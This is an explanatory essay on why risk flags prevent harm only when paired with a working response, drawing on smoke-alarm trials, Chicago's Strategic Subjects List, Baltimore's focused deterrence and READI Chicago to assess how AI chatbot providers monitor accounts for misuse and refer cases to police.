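# Why risk flags fail without a working response, and what this means for AI misuse monitoring

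## What is a risk flag, and what must follow it for harm to fall?

A risk flag is a label, applied by software or a person, that marks someone or an account as more likely than others to be involved in harm. Police departments have flagged people they thought likely to shoot someone or be shot. Companies that run AI chatbots flag accounts whose owners seem to be planning violence, preparing a fraud or thinking of suicide. A flag is a prediction, and it prevents no harm until someone acts on it. The response is whatever someone does because of the flag, such as issuing a warning, limiting what the account can do, banning it or calling someone outside the company.

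A smoke alarm works the same way. The noise is a flag that a fire is likely. The people in the house still have to wake, get out and call the fire brigade. If they sleep through it, the house burns just as it would have without an alarm. Smoke alarms also go off when there is no fire, often because of burnt toast.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools scan what ChatGPT users write and do, and flag some accounts and conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it, which means passing it to more senior or specialist reviewers inside the company. Escalation does nothing to the user by itself, though it may lead to a better choice of response. Referral means passing a case to someone outside the company, such as the police, a parent, a trusted contact or a crisis service. OpenAI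 notifies the police when it judges that conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists milder responses, including warning users and limiting their access. A ban does not always come with a referral. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned one account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police later alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people.

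Much of this depends on account-level monitoring, which means judging misuse from an account's behavior over time and across conversations rather than from one message. A question about when a school lets out is ordinary unless it follows weeks of messages about hating classmates. OpenAI makes the same point more generally, saying that some risks become visible only as a pattern. But one person can hold several accounts and a household can share one, so the company has to infer who is behind the behavior it has flagged.

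### The chain from flag to prevented harm

How much good a flagging system does depends on several quantities multiplied together:

> **harms averted = cases in the population × share flagged × share of those who receive the response × share of those for whom it works − harms the responses cause**

"Cases" here are people who would do or suffer the harm if nobody intervened. Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. Suppose a system flags 90% of cases, staff respond to half of those, and the response works for a fifth of the people it reaches. The system then averts 9% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2), minus any harm the responses cause.

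Because the terms multiply, the benefit is zero if any one of them is zero. A perfect detector prevents no harm if the response never works, and an excellent response prevents none if staff never deliver it. In both cases, the subtraction still applies if staff do anything to flagged people, so a system with no benefit can have a negative overall effect. If the harmful activity moves to another account, service or method (displacement), the response counts in this formula as one that did not work.

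These failures are familiar in policing. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluates a Chicago police list of people at high risk of gun violence. It begins with reasons why more accurate predictions might not reduce crime. A prediction can be too vague about place or time to use. If the old method was very poor, a new one can be several times more accurate and still miss nearly everyone who goes on to kill. Officers may ignore the prediction. The prevention program may never reach the person, or may reach them and fail. Vagueness and low accuracy are faults in the prediction, but a police department could fix both and still prevent no crime if its officers ignored the list or the program failed.

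A London experiment with smoke alarms shows that a warning system can fail before any warning is given. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002), in *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*, reported on the distribution of 20,050 free alarms, with fittings, brochures and installation on request, in a deprived part of the inner city. Fire injuries did not fall. Two years later, in a sample of homes, 16% of those in the giveaway areas had a working alarm, against 17% in areas without the giveaway. Most of the free alarms were not installed, so they could not trigger any of the later steps.

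Working smoke alarms can halve the risk of death, according to Lord, Feldman and colleagues (2026) in *Burn Prevention in the Home*, so the device itself was not at fault. In a Canadian program that did send firefighters to inspect and install alarms in people's homes, *Community Fire Risk Reduction* found fewer fires after the visits, while leaflets and door hangers made no difference. Counting the alarms handed out in London would have suggested a success. An AI provider that counts the accounts it has flagged has much the same problem, since that number describes the start of the chain and gives little information about the end.

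The formula leaves out the effect that a response to one person can have on others. Saunders and colleagues describe a possible "cooling" effect, in which removing or deterring some active offenders reduces crime among people nobody targeted. An evaluator who counts only flagged people would miss that benefit. It still requires a response that changes somebody's behavior, so it doesn't occur when that step is zero.

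### Base rates and false positives

The harms that matter most are rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the method that produces them is fairly accurate. The base rate is the share of a population that will do or suffer the harm in a given period. A false positive is a person or account flagged wrongly. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people or accounts that were flagged correctly.

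Every number in this example is invented except the number of users. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose each user has one account and one in a million is planning serious violence, which makes about 900 people. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Few real detectors are likely to be that good.

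| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 890 | about 900,000 |
| Not flagged | about 10 | about 899 million |

The positive predictive value is about 890 divided by 900,890, or roughly one in a thousand. Although the detector classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are planning nothing. Adding users does not change this proportion. With the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the same assumptions give about 1,190 true flags and 1.2 million false ones.

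What does alter it is the base rate. If one person in a thousand were planning violence, the identical detector would be right about half the time. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation into one formula. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a tool flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags anyone else. Then:

> **positive predictive value = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / likelihood ratio))**

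The hypothetical detector has a likelihood ratio of 990 (its 99% true positive rate divided by its 0.1% false positive rate). At a base rate of one in a million, it would need a ratio of about a million for half its flags to be right. To reach that, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in a million, instead of one in a thousand.

Real tools fall well short of the invented one. Pollanen estimated that the scores American courts use to decide whom to hold before trial have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 for violence. Where 3% of released defendants are later arrested for a violent felony, a tool with a ratio of 4 is right about one time in nine when it labels someone high risk. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because the same people are still labeled high risk.

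Pollanen also shows that heavier surveillance can make flags less accurate. If police stop and arrest people in one neighborhood more often, residents who will never commit violence accumulate more recorded "risk factors", and a tool that counts those factors wrongly flags more of them. In Pollanen's illustration, two groups have the same 3% base rate, but flags are right 64% of the time in one group and 11% in the other. A similar problem probably affects novelists and crime reporters who use chatbots, because their accounts contain a lot of violent material for harmless reasons.

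Studies of text-screening software support the same conclusion, although they cover harms that are more common and mostly milder than planned violence. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety filter and projected its error rates onto traffic in which 1% of messages were harmful. For social engineering, bullying and the recruitment of money mules, between 18% and 36% of flags would be right. The filter made no false flags in three other categories, but each was tested on fewer than 120 harmless English examples, too few to rule out an error rate at which only one flag in five would be right. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) studied abusive or manipulative messages to chatbots. Detectors flagged 3.00% of user messages, but after correcting for wrong flags, the researchers estimated that only 0.90% were abusive or manipulative.

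A stricter detector helps up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches cuts false flags very quickly, but if the system requires too many, it also starts to miss the people it was built to find.

Human review is another remedy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers keep 90% of the true flags in the ChatGPT example and dismiss 99.9% of the false ones. About 800 true flags and 900 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct, which is a large improvement. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because the same alarming short story could mislead both. Reviewing 900,000 flags at ten minutes each would also take 150,000 hours.

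A weak flag can still be useful. In the example, a flagged account is nearly a thousand times more likely than a randomly chosen one to belong to someone planning violence. Some criminologists argue, as Saunders and colleagues report, that wrongly flagging a person usually does less harm than missing an offender, so acting on weak predictions can still be worthwhile. Whether it is depends on the response. The example has 890 true flags. If half of all flagged people receive a response, it stops one in ten of the true cases it reaches, and each true case would otherwise have led to one serious harm, the company averts about 45 harms. But the response also reaches 450,000 people who were planning nothing, and if it does comparable harm to one in 10,000 of them, it causes another 45 harms, which cancels the benefit.

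A short on-screen warning might pass that test, but a police visit is much less likely to. The case for referral therefore depends on how often the flag is right after review and on what the outsider can do with it. On the same figures, a perfect detector would avert less than one additional harm, while a response that worked twice as often would avert about 45 more.

### Knowing whether the response did anything

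Harm rises and falls for reasons unrelated to any response, so a drop after a response begins does not show that the response caused it. To show that the response reduced harm, an evaluator has to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, over the same period. The difference in harm between the two groups is the treatment effect.

Homicides in Chicago fell after the police began using their list, but Saunders and colleagues found that the decline had started before the list existed. For the Canadian fire-safety program, a comparison group helps show how much of the decline might have happened anyway. *Community Fire Risk Reduction* reports that fire rates fell by 64% in the homes that firefighters visited and by 14.6% in the comparison group, so the visits probably don't account for the whole drop. The remaining gap is large, though it could partly reflect differences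 between the two groups of households.

A randomized trial addresses that doubt by choosing at random which people, or which whole groups, receive the response. Random selection makes those who receive it and those who don't alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them that is too large to be chance is the effect of the response.

In the London smoke alarm study, a trial of this kind, researchers paired 40 electoral wards by level of deprivation and gave out free alarms in 20 of them (Ehrlich 2003, *Providing free smoke alarms did not reduce fire related injuries*). Over two years there were 40.3 fire injuries per 100,000 people a year in the wards with free alarms and 32.5 in the others. The plausible results ranged from a 10% reduction in injuries to a 90% increase, so the difference is not evidence that the alarms did harm. The range was this wide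 even with 147,444 households in the study, which illustrates how hard it is to measure effects on rare events. A response that works in one population can also fail in another. Ehrlich notes that an earlier giveaway of similar alarms in Oklahoma City had favorable results, and suggests that tenancy and mistrust of authority may have kept Londoners from installing theirs.

That caution applies to any lesson an AI company draws from policing. In gun violence, police and community programs have identified people at high risk and tried to intervene, and researchers have counted the shootings afterwards. The police usually have a name, an address and an arrest record, and they can visit the person or make an arrest. A chatbot provider has an account and whatever its owner chose to type. It may learn of a plan before anyone else does, and it can change what the account can do within seconds, but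 a person it bans keeps every other means of doing harm and can try to open a new account. Which lessons from gun violence apply to a company that knows its users mainly through their accounts?

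## What happened when Chicago police received a list of people at risk of being shot?

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, a spreadsheet of 426 people whom a statistical model and police analysts had judged to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. Saunders and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, evaluated the pilot by following the people on the list for a year. They found no detectable effect on how many of those people became victims of shootings or homicides. They also found that officers had done very little with the list, which makes the result harder to interpret.

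### How the model and the analysts chose 426 people

Version 1.0 of the model estimated who would become a homicide victim, not who would shoot someone. Its only two inputs were first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims, both based on arrests. If police had once arrested Ann and Ben together and someone later killed Ben, Ann had a first-degree link. If police had instead arrested Ann with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Ann had a second-degree link. The approach drew on work by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had observed that committing crimes with violent people raises a person's own risk of violence.

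The model added up each person's links over five years, giving more weight to recent ones. It then fitted a curve in which each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. For people with many links, the curve produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues thought these figures probably reflected the shape of the curve more than real risk, and the scores stopped at "500+".

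Analysts at police headquarters then reviewed the scores. The plan was to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. That would have produced at least 440 names, so the analysts evidently departed from it. They used police intelligence as well as the scores, and left off some of the highest-scoring people.

Of the people on the list, 96% were men and 77% were African American, and their average age at their latest arrest was under 23. Police already knew them well, with an average of 19 earlier arrests each.

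### What commanders did with the list

Headquarters called the listed people "persons of interest" and said it would hold commanders accountable at COMPSTAT meetings, where senior officers regularly question commanders about crime in their districts. It gave commanders no specific instructions, but they were supposed to tailor their actions to each person and, where possible, use the programs in the department's existing gang strategy. Hollywood, one of the three evaluators, said in a later presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that the list also stayed the same throughout the evaluation. A listed person's score therefore did not change if someone killed one of their friends that summer.

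The researchers interviewed 43 commanders or their deputies and watched 48 COMPSTAT presentations at 17 meetings. In 33 of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. In six, someone acknowledged it and moved on. In the other nine, senior officers discussed it and offered some guidance, such as letting beat officers take the lead in contacting people, or finding ways to detain them for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses. The researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up. Their observations began in October 2013, so they could have missed some early enthusiasm.

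Seven districts assigned officers to find the listed people, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, and five did some of both. In one district, the commander or a deputy also visited listed people or their families to tell them about the risk, along with a representative of a nonprofit that helps people with criminal records. This was a small trial of focused deterrence, which pairs a direct warning about sanctions with offers of help. The trial reached fewer than 5% of the people on the list, and the researchers could not tell whether any of them received services.

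Contact with the police did increase. Over the following year, listed people were about 50% more likely than similar unlisted people to have a contact card, which officers use to record street encounters, and 39% more likely to have any recorded interaction with the department. Part of that increase may come from officers recording more of their encounters, since those who knew that commanders wanted contact had a reason to write more cards. Saunders and colleagues doubted that the pilot was a prevention strategy at all.

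### Measuring the effect

The police were unwilling to choose at random who went on the list, so the researchers used two weaker comparisons. One used monthly homicide counts for the whole city from 2004 onwards. After the list arrived, there were 3.9 fewer homicides a month than the earlier pattern predicted. The researchers then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis with false start dates. They found a bigger drop for each of the six months before April 2013, up to 6.3 homicides a month for February, which is evidence that the decline began before the list arrived.

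The citywide test had little chance of detecting a benefit. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the list came out, three were on it. Saving all three would have lowered the count by one death every four months, in a city that averaged 38 homicides a month. The police might also have prevented killings by listed people, but the effect would still have had to be very large for the test to detect it.

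The other comparison followed individuals, which was possible because the selection had been inconsistent. The district quotas put people with fairly low scores from quieter districts on the list, while some people with higher scores elsewhere were left off. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them so that as a group they resembled the people on the list. Each person's weight was p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that someone with their record would be on the list. Someone with a 50% chance had a weight of 1, and someone with a 1% chance had a weight of about 0.01. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 273 people.

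The two groups matched well on age, sex, race and arrest history, but less well on risk. Listed people had an average risk score of 269, compared with 209 in the weighted comparison group, and the researchers adjusted for that difference in the final analysis.

In the table below, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The intervals, calculated from the published estimates and standard errors, show roughly which true effects are compatible with the data.

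| Outcome over one year | Ratio, listed to unlisted | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 | .58 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 | .96 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 | .01 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 | .33 |
| Any of these | 1.18 | 0.66 to 2.13 | .58 |

The paper gives two homicide rates for the 17,754 people who were not on the list, 0.4% and 0.036%. That group had 64 homicide victims, or 0.36%, so the lower figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point. The error changes how good the original predictions look, because the 0.7% rate among listed people is about twice 0.36% but about 20 times 0.036%.

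### Why the null result does not settle whether intervention works

The estimate for shooting victims leans slightly towards a benefit, but its interval runs from a 63% reduction to a 75% increase. The study could easily have missed a one-third reduction in shootings among listed people, which would be a major success. The interval for homicides is even wider. With 426 people and one year of follow-up, there were too few shootings for a much more precise estimate. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in an online catalog of policing studies, records the result as "No evidence of effect", which is accurate but doesn't mean the study ruled out an effect.

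A larger sample would have narrowed the interval but would not have shown what had failed. Evaluators distinguish between two explanations when a program shows no benefit. In a theory failure, staff deliver the response as intended and it doesn't change what people do. In an implementation failure, the response never reaches the intended people, or reaches them in a form too weak to test the idea behind it. A theory failure is a reason to drop the idea, but after an implementation failure it makes sense to deliver the response properly and measure again.

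Saunders and colleagues did not choose between the two explanations. Their evidence points mostly towards implementation failure, though of an unusual kind, because headquarters had not specified a response for officers to deliver. Their statistics compared everyone on the list with similar people who were off it, whether or not an officer had acted. The ratio of 0.80 therefore estimates the effect of being on the list. It is almost no help in estimating the effect of a home visit with a job offer, because hardly anyone received one.

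The pilot tested one weak theory, that more routine contact with the police would reduce shootings. The results don't support it, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. The theory was weak because officers already stopped these people often, and nobody had told the officers what to say when they stopped them again.

The flag was part of the problem. The score did not distinguish people who threatened others from people who were in danger themselves, perhaps because of gambling or drug use, and the two groups probably need different responses. The researchers suggest that commanders may have hesitated to act without orders because the model had identified the people on the list as potential victims.

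### Why did arrests for shootings rise?

The only clear difference between the groups was in arrests for shootings. Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings, against five in the matched comparison group. These numbers are very small, and the researchers tested five outcomes. If the list had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one result this statistically strong.

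If the difference is real, the program may have backfired and led listed people to shoot others more often. Or they may have been no more violent than before, but detectives used the list to look for suspects. The police department told the researchers that officers did check the people on the list when there was a shooting.

Saunders and colleagues favored the second explanation, and most of their evidence fits it. The extra street contact explained almost none of the rise in arrests, as one would expect if detectives were working from a list of names. Listed people's risk of being shot did not rise, although victims and offenders in Chicago are often the same people. The researchers also note that no commander mentioned a surge of shootings by listed people, but this is weak evidence because commanders rarely mentioned the list.

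The dates of the shootings could have helped show whether the list backfired, because it could not have caused a shooting that happened before it existed. Police records gave a date for only five of the nine cases. One of those shootings came before the list and four came after, and the proportion was similar among unlisted people.

A third possibility is that the people on the list were already more likely to be arrested. The headquarters analysts used police intelligence to decide who went on the list. If they picked people they already suspected of shootings, those people would have had more arrests afterwards even if nobody had looked at the list again. The researchers had no measure of that intelligence, so their matching could not adjust for it.

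If detectives used the list to find suspects, they may have solved shootings that would otherwise have gone unsolved, and the researchers say that the pilot may have "improved justice" in that way. But the list was created to prevent violence, and the model behind it estimated only who was likely to be killed, so a name on the list gave detectives very little reason to think that the person had fired a gun. Using the list this way also makes arrests a poor measure of prevention, because it can raise the number of arrests without changing the number of shootings.

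### Later versions and the end of the program

The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) accepted that the pilot had not shown a benefit but called the findings outdated. By then the department was using version 5, which it described as more than three times as accurate. That version relied mainly on people's own records, such as how often they had been shot or arrested for violence or weapons offenses. The department also correctly pointed out that the researchers had not evaluated the model itself.

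The department had less support for describing the study as a test of its Custom Notifications program, in which police, community members and service workers visited people at home to warn them and offer support. Only one district had made such visits to listed people during the pilot. The department said that by 2016 every district was making them. The visits were at least a defined response, and they deserved their own trial.

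Saunders told Chicago magazine that a better list would probably not change the findings, because the police had no intervention tied to it: "it almost doesn't matter how good the list is." Better prediction was possible. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate model built from Chicago police records. About 13% of the 500 people the model ranked highest were shot within 18 months.

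In May 2016 the department reported that three out of four of that year's shooting victims were on the list. This claim is hard to assess because, by the time of version 5, anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score. If everyone with a score counted as being on the list, the figure is weak evidence that the list was accurate, since 79% of homicide victims during the pilot year had an arrest history.

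The best account of the later versions is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. A driver arrested once for speeding could have a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests could not. No one updated the scores from August 2016 to January 2019. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed 16.3% as gang members.

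The reuse the researchers had noticed in 2013 also became more routine. From March 2015, officers wrote the scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria to select people for a program of tougher prosecution, and the department sometimes sent scores to county prosecutors. Under department rules, a person who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges at the next arrest, even without a previous conviction. Yet in the summer of 2016, the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said the department did not use the list to target people for arrest.

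Civil rights groups had objected to much of this for years. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois complained that the police would not explain how the formula worked, and that people on the list faced enhanced prosecution and armed officers at their doors. Critics also called the list racial profiling. The department replied that no version had used race, gender, ethnicity or neighborhood. Even without race as an input, uneven policing can raise some groups' scores, as in Pollanen's analysis. The Inspector General found that the racial makeup of the people with scores matched that of arrests in Chicago. The scores also counted arrests that had ended without charges or in acquittal.

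In January 2019, the department replaced the list with a sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which sorted people into tiers. According to Hollywood, no plan for intervening ever emerged for that version, and the department asked RAND to evaluate its real-time crime centers instead. The department shut the program down on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

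The ACLU of Illinois responded that the police should never have used the databases, citing "a study showing them ineffective". The study supports a narrower criticism, because it covered one version and could not rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. But the police went on to score hundreds of thousands of people without finding out whether anything they did with the scores reduced shootings. Evaluations of focused deterrence in other cities, and of READI Chicago, a later program of jobs and therapy, come much closer to testing a response.

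## Which programs that joined identification to a response reduced shootings?

In one of Baltimore's most violent police districts, shootings and homicides fell by about 30% after the city began warning high-risk people, offering them help and arresting those it suspected of violence. READI Chicago, which offered high-risk men a job and therapy, had no detectable effect on its main measure of violence, though it seems to have worked for men referred by outreach workers. Other programs collapsed or had mixed results. Unlike the officers who received Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, the staff of these programs knew what they were supposed to do for the people they identified, so researchers could test whether that response worked.

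### How focused deterrence works

Focused deterrence began in Boston in the mid-1990s. A group of police, social workers, community members and academics studied killings among the city's young people and found that most came from ongoing disputes among a very small number of gang members. The police already knew these gang members well. The group responded with Operation Ceasefire, which Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of Focused Deterrence* dates to 1996.

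Its staff told gang members directly, in street conversations and at meetings known as call-ins, that a shooting would lead the authorities to act against the whole gang. When a gang shot someone, police, prosecutors and probation officers used whatever legal means they had against its members, such as serving old warrants, disrupting drug sales or tightening probation conditions. Outreach workers and residents meanwhile urged them to stop shooting and offered them services. Gang members had to see that the shooting had caused the crackdown, because they could not learn what to avoid if police cracked down at arbitrary times.

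Gun violence in Boston fell sharply as soon as Ceasefire started, according to *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026). But violence was falling in many American cities in the late 1990s, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the program caused the drop.

Kapustin and colleagues evaluated a more recent version in Baltimore, where the evidence is better. The city launched its Group Violence Reduction Strategy in January 2022 in the Western district, which has about 30,600 residents. In the years before, shooters had killed or wounded about one resident in 200 every year. Researchers working with the city counted 18 criminally active groups there, with roughly 615 to 735 members, or about 2% of the population. The strategy works like this:

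1. Each week, police review recent shootings that involved suspected group members. They pick out people who seem likely to shoot someone or be shot, such as a victim's friend who might retaliate. They also list people they suspect of recent shootings, as targets for investigation and arrest.
2. A detective, an outreach worker and a community member visit each person chosen for a warning. They explain that he is at high risk, and that violence will draw concentrated police attention. The community member condemns the shootings and urges him to accept help.
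3. The outreach worker, from one of two nonprofits, offers services such as counseling, job training or emergency relocation, and stays in touch afterwards.
4. Police and prosecutors build cases against people who continue to shoot, often arresting several members of a group together.

The program carried out most of this. In the first 18 months it took on 276 people, 179 for a warning and 97 as targets for arrest. Staff spoke directly to 85% of the people chosen for a warning. Ninety people accepted services, nearly all of which included counseling or life coaching, and police arrested 110. Hardly anyone in the Chicago pilot received anything comparable.

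### Did shootings fall in Baltimore?

The city chose the Western district because it had more shootings than any other, so a simple comparison with the rest of Baltimore would have been misleading. The researchers used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, which built a comparison from small police beats that had not yet joined the program. They weighted the beats so that their combined trend before 2022 resembled the Western district's, and gave more weight to earlier periods that looked like the period after the launch. They then measured the effect as the gap that opened up between the district and this comparison.

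Over 18 months, the number of people shot or killed was 30% lower than the comparison predicted, or about 71 fewer victims. This result remained statistically significant after correction for testing four types of crime (adjusted p = .04). Carjackings fell by 39%, but that result was not significant after correction (adjusted p = .11). Robberies and aggravated assaults showed no detectable change, which is roughly what one would expect if the program affected the groups behind the shootings and not crime in general.

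Shootings do not seem to have moved elsewhere. Estimates for neighboring beats, and for a district where the same groups had ties, all showed small declines, though none was statistically significant. Residents also called the emergency number about as often as before for each gunshot detected by acoustic sensors, so the drop probably did not happen because people had stopped calling the police. The sensors recorded only 8.6% less gunfire, which could be due to chance. Much gunfire hits nobody, so shootings and gunfire need not fall by the same percentage, but the sensor data are still weaker support than hoped.

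The police made about as many arrests as they would have without the program. Arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81%, and other arrests fell slightly.

This result warrants caution because it comes from one district, which was not chosen at random, and because several of the researchers had helped the city run the program. Three were being paid for that work, though Kapustin and Chalfin had no such ties. Still, violence in the district had been high for years, so the fall is unlikely to be just the end of an unusually bad spell.

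The evidence for the whole city is less clear. Baltimore's homicide rate fell by about 60% between 2022 and 2025, as the program spread to other districts. Kapustin and colleagues estimated that the rate over those years was 25% below what trends in other large cities would predict. Since the Western district had about 16% of the city's shootings and homicides, a 30% decline there would account for only five of those 25 percentage points. The program's expansion might explain much of the rest, but so might a new chief prosecutor or other changes. Another statistical method, which the researchers considered less suitable, gave a much smaller citywide effect that could easily have been due to chance.

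### What might have caused the decline

A program like this could reduce shootings by making people fear a specific punishment, giving them reasons to live differently, or jailing them. It could also affect people it never contacted, because preventing a shooting also prevents any retaliation for it.

Kapustin and colleagues made rough estimates for two of these. If jail kept half of the 110 arrested people off the streets, and those people faced the same 13% risk of being shot that Heller and colleagues found among the highest-risk people in Chicago, the arrests prevented about seven of the 71 shootings. If the services worked as well as READI Chicago did for its most responsive participants, they prevented four or five more. Together that is about a sixth of the decline. The true share could be much larger, because these figures count only shootings in which these people would have been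 victims, not any they would have committed.

Studies of large gang arrests also suggest that removing people from a community can reduce shootings. In two that the researchers cite, police arrested about 0.1% of a community's population, with no warnings or services, and shootings fell substantially. In Baltimore, however, many of those arrested were soon free again. They were more likely than similar people to be arrested over the next three months, which could not have happened if most of them had still been in jail.

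Fear of punishment is harder to measure. The researchers compared people who had received only a warning with similar people elsewhere in Baltimore, and found no difference in arrests. But only about 7% of the comparison group were arrested in a given quarter, and the study could not have detected a fall of less than 11 percentage points, so the result would not have been statistically significant even if every warned person had stopped committing crimes. The study also found no change in how often the program's participants were shot, but this is weak evidence too, because it followed only 163 people for about six months.

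The remaining evidence comes from the researchers' interviews with 24 participants, who described avoiding certain friends and streets after learning that the police were watching them. Deterrence would produce this kind of behavior. But all of the interviewees were actively using the program's services, and people who had ignored the warning or gone to prison might have answered differently.

### What the systematic reviews found

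Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018), in *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control*, combined 24 evaluations and found a moderate reduction in crime on average. None of the evaluations was a randomized trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Half covered programs aimed at gangs or similar groups, according to *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021). Nine of the others covered open-air drug markets, and their average effect was only borderline significant, according to *Psychosocial Interventions Preventing Gang Related Crime Among Young People* (2025).

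Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026) updated their earlier review in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, which covered 50 evaluations, nine of them randomized. Crime was 23% lower on average in the groups or places that received a program, and 16% lower in the randomized trials. Programs aimed at gangs and gun violence among groups had the largest effects.

These figures cover many kinds of crime, so they are not estimates of how much shootings fell. They may also be too high, because a city that abandons its program after a year may never publish an evaluation for a review to include.

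One explanation for the smaller benefits in the randomized trials is that weaker studies exaggerate the effect, which fits the pattern in the 2018 review. Another, from Kapustin and colleagues, is that most of the randomized trials tested warnings given to individuals, whereas the original idea was to change the behavior of whole groups. If a program warns only one member of a gang, his friends can still draw him into the next dispute. Both explanations could be true, and researchers cannot separate them using the existing trials.

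The trials that Kapustin and colleagues describe had varied results:

| Place | Who received the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County, Illinois | Young people about to leave detention | 18% fewer arrests, 43% fewer for violence |
| Sacramento, California | Prolific offenders, visited by police | Fewer rearrests, marginally significant |
| Melbourne, Australia | Frequent offenders, visited by police | Fewer arrests |
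| New York State | People on parole, at group meetings | Fewer parole violations, no clear change in arrests |
| West Midlands, England | Organized crime groups | Members 35% less likely to be arrested |

Researchers in New York City also chose neighborhoods at random. They found no detectable difference in crime between neighborhoods with meetings and those without, but there were too few neighborhoods to rule out a moderate effect. The English trial is the only one of the five that assigned whole groups. Its result is encouraging, although organized crime in the West Midlands is quite different from a feud between armed groups in Baltimore.

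None of the results in the table is a count of shootings. As in the Chicago pilot, arrests are an imperfect measure of shootings because they also depend on how closely officers watch the people in the program. The best evidence that focused deterrence reduces shootings still comes from nonrandomized studies like the one in Baltimore.

### READI Chicago: a job and therapy instead of a threat

READI Chicago left out the threat of punishment. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested the program in a randomized trial of 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. An algorithm that used police records picked 1,232 of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighborhoods referred 878, and the other 346 were leaving jail or prison, or were on parole. A lottery selected about half of the men in each group to receive an offer to join.

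The program offered an 18-month subsidized job of up to 29.5 hours a week, starting at about the local minimum wage. On three mornings a week, participants also attended group cognitive behavioral therapy, where they practiced noticing the thoughts that can turn an insult into a shooting and responding more safely. They received a $25 gift card for each session. The job was meant to bring men to the therapy, give them somewhere to practice, and provide an alternative to illegal work. The researchers did not expect it to reduce violence by itself, since earlier programs that offered only temporary work had mostly failed to do so.

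The men found through each of the three routes were in great danger. Among those who received no offer, there were 11 shootings or killings per 100 men over 20 months, about 52 times the rate for Chicago as a whole. The algorithm had predicted much higher risk for the men it chose than for those referred by outreach workers, but the two groups were shot or killed at about the same rate, so the outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in police records.

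Of the men offered the program, 55% started it. The figure was 78% for men referred by outreach workers, 60% for those coming from jail or prison, and 37% for those chosen by the algorithm, many of whom the staff could not find. So nearly two-thirds of the men the algorithm flagged never received the response, even though the prediction was good and the program was well funded.

Before analyzing the results, the researchers committed to one main outcome, an index that gave equal weight to being shot or killed, being arrested for a shooting or homicide, and being arrested for other serious violence. They also planned to examine each part separately and to compare the three referral routes. They adjusted the p-values for the parts of the index, and for the outreach group, to allow for the extra tests.

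The table shows the estimated effects on men who started the program, compared with similar men who had no offer.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | p-value | Referred by outreach workers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main index (standard deviations) | −0.05 | .26 | −0.13 | .03 |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% | .13 | −79% | .03 |
| Being shot or killed | −12% | .83 | −43% | .08 |
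| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% | .73 | −10% | .79 |

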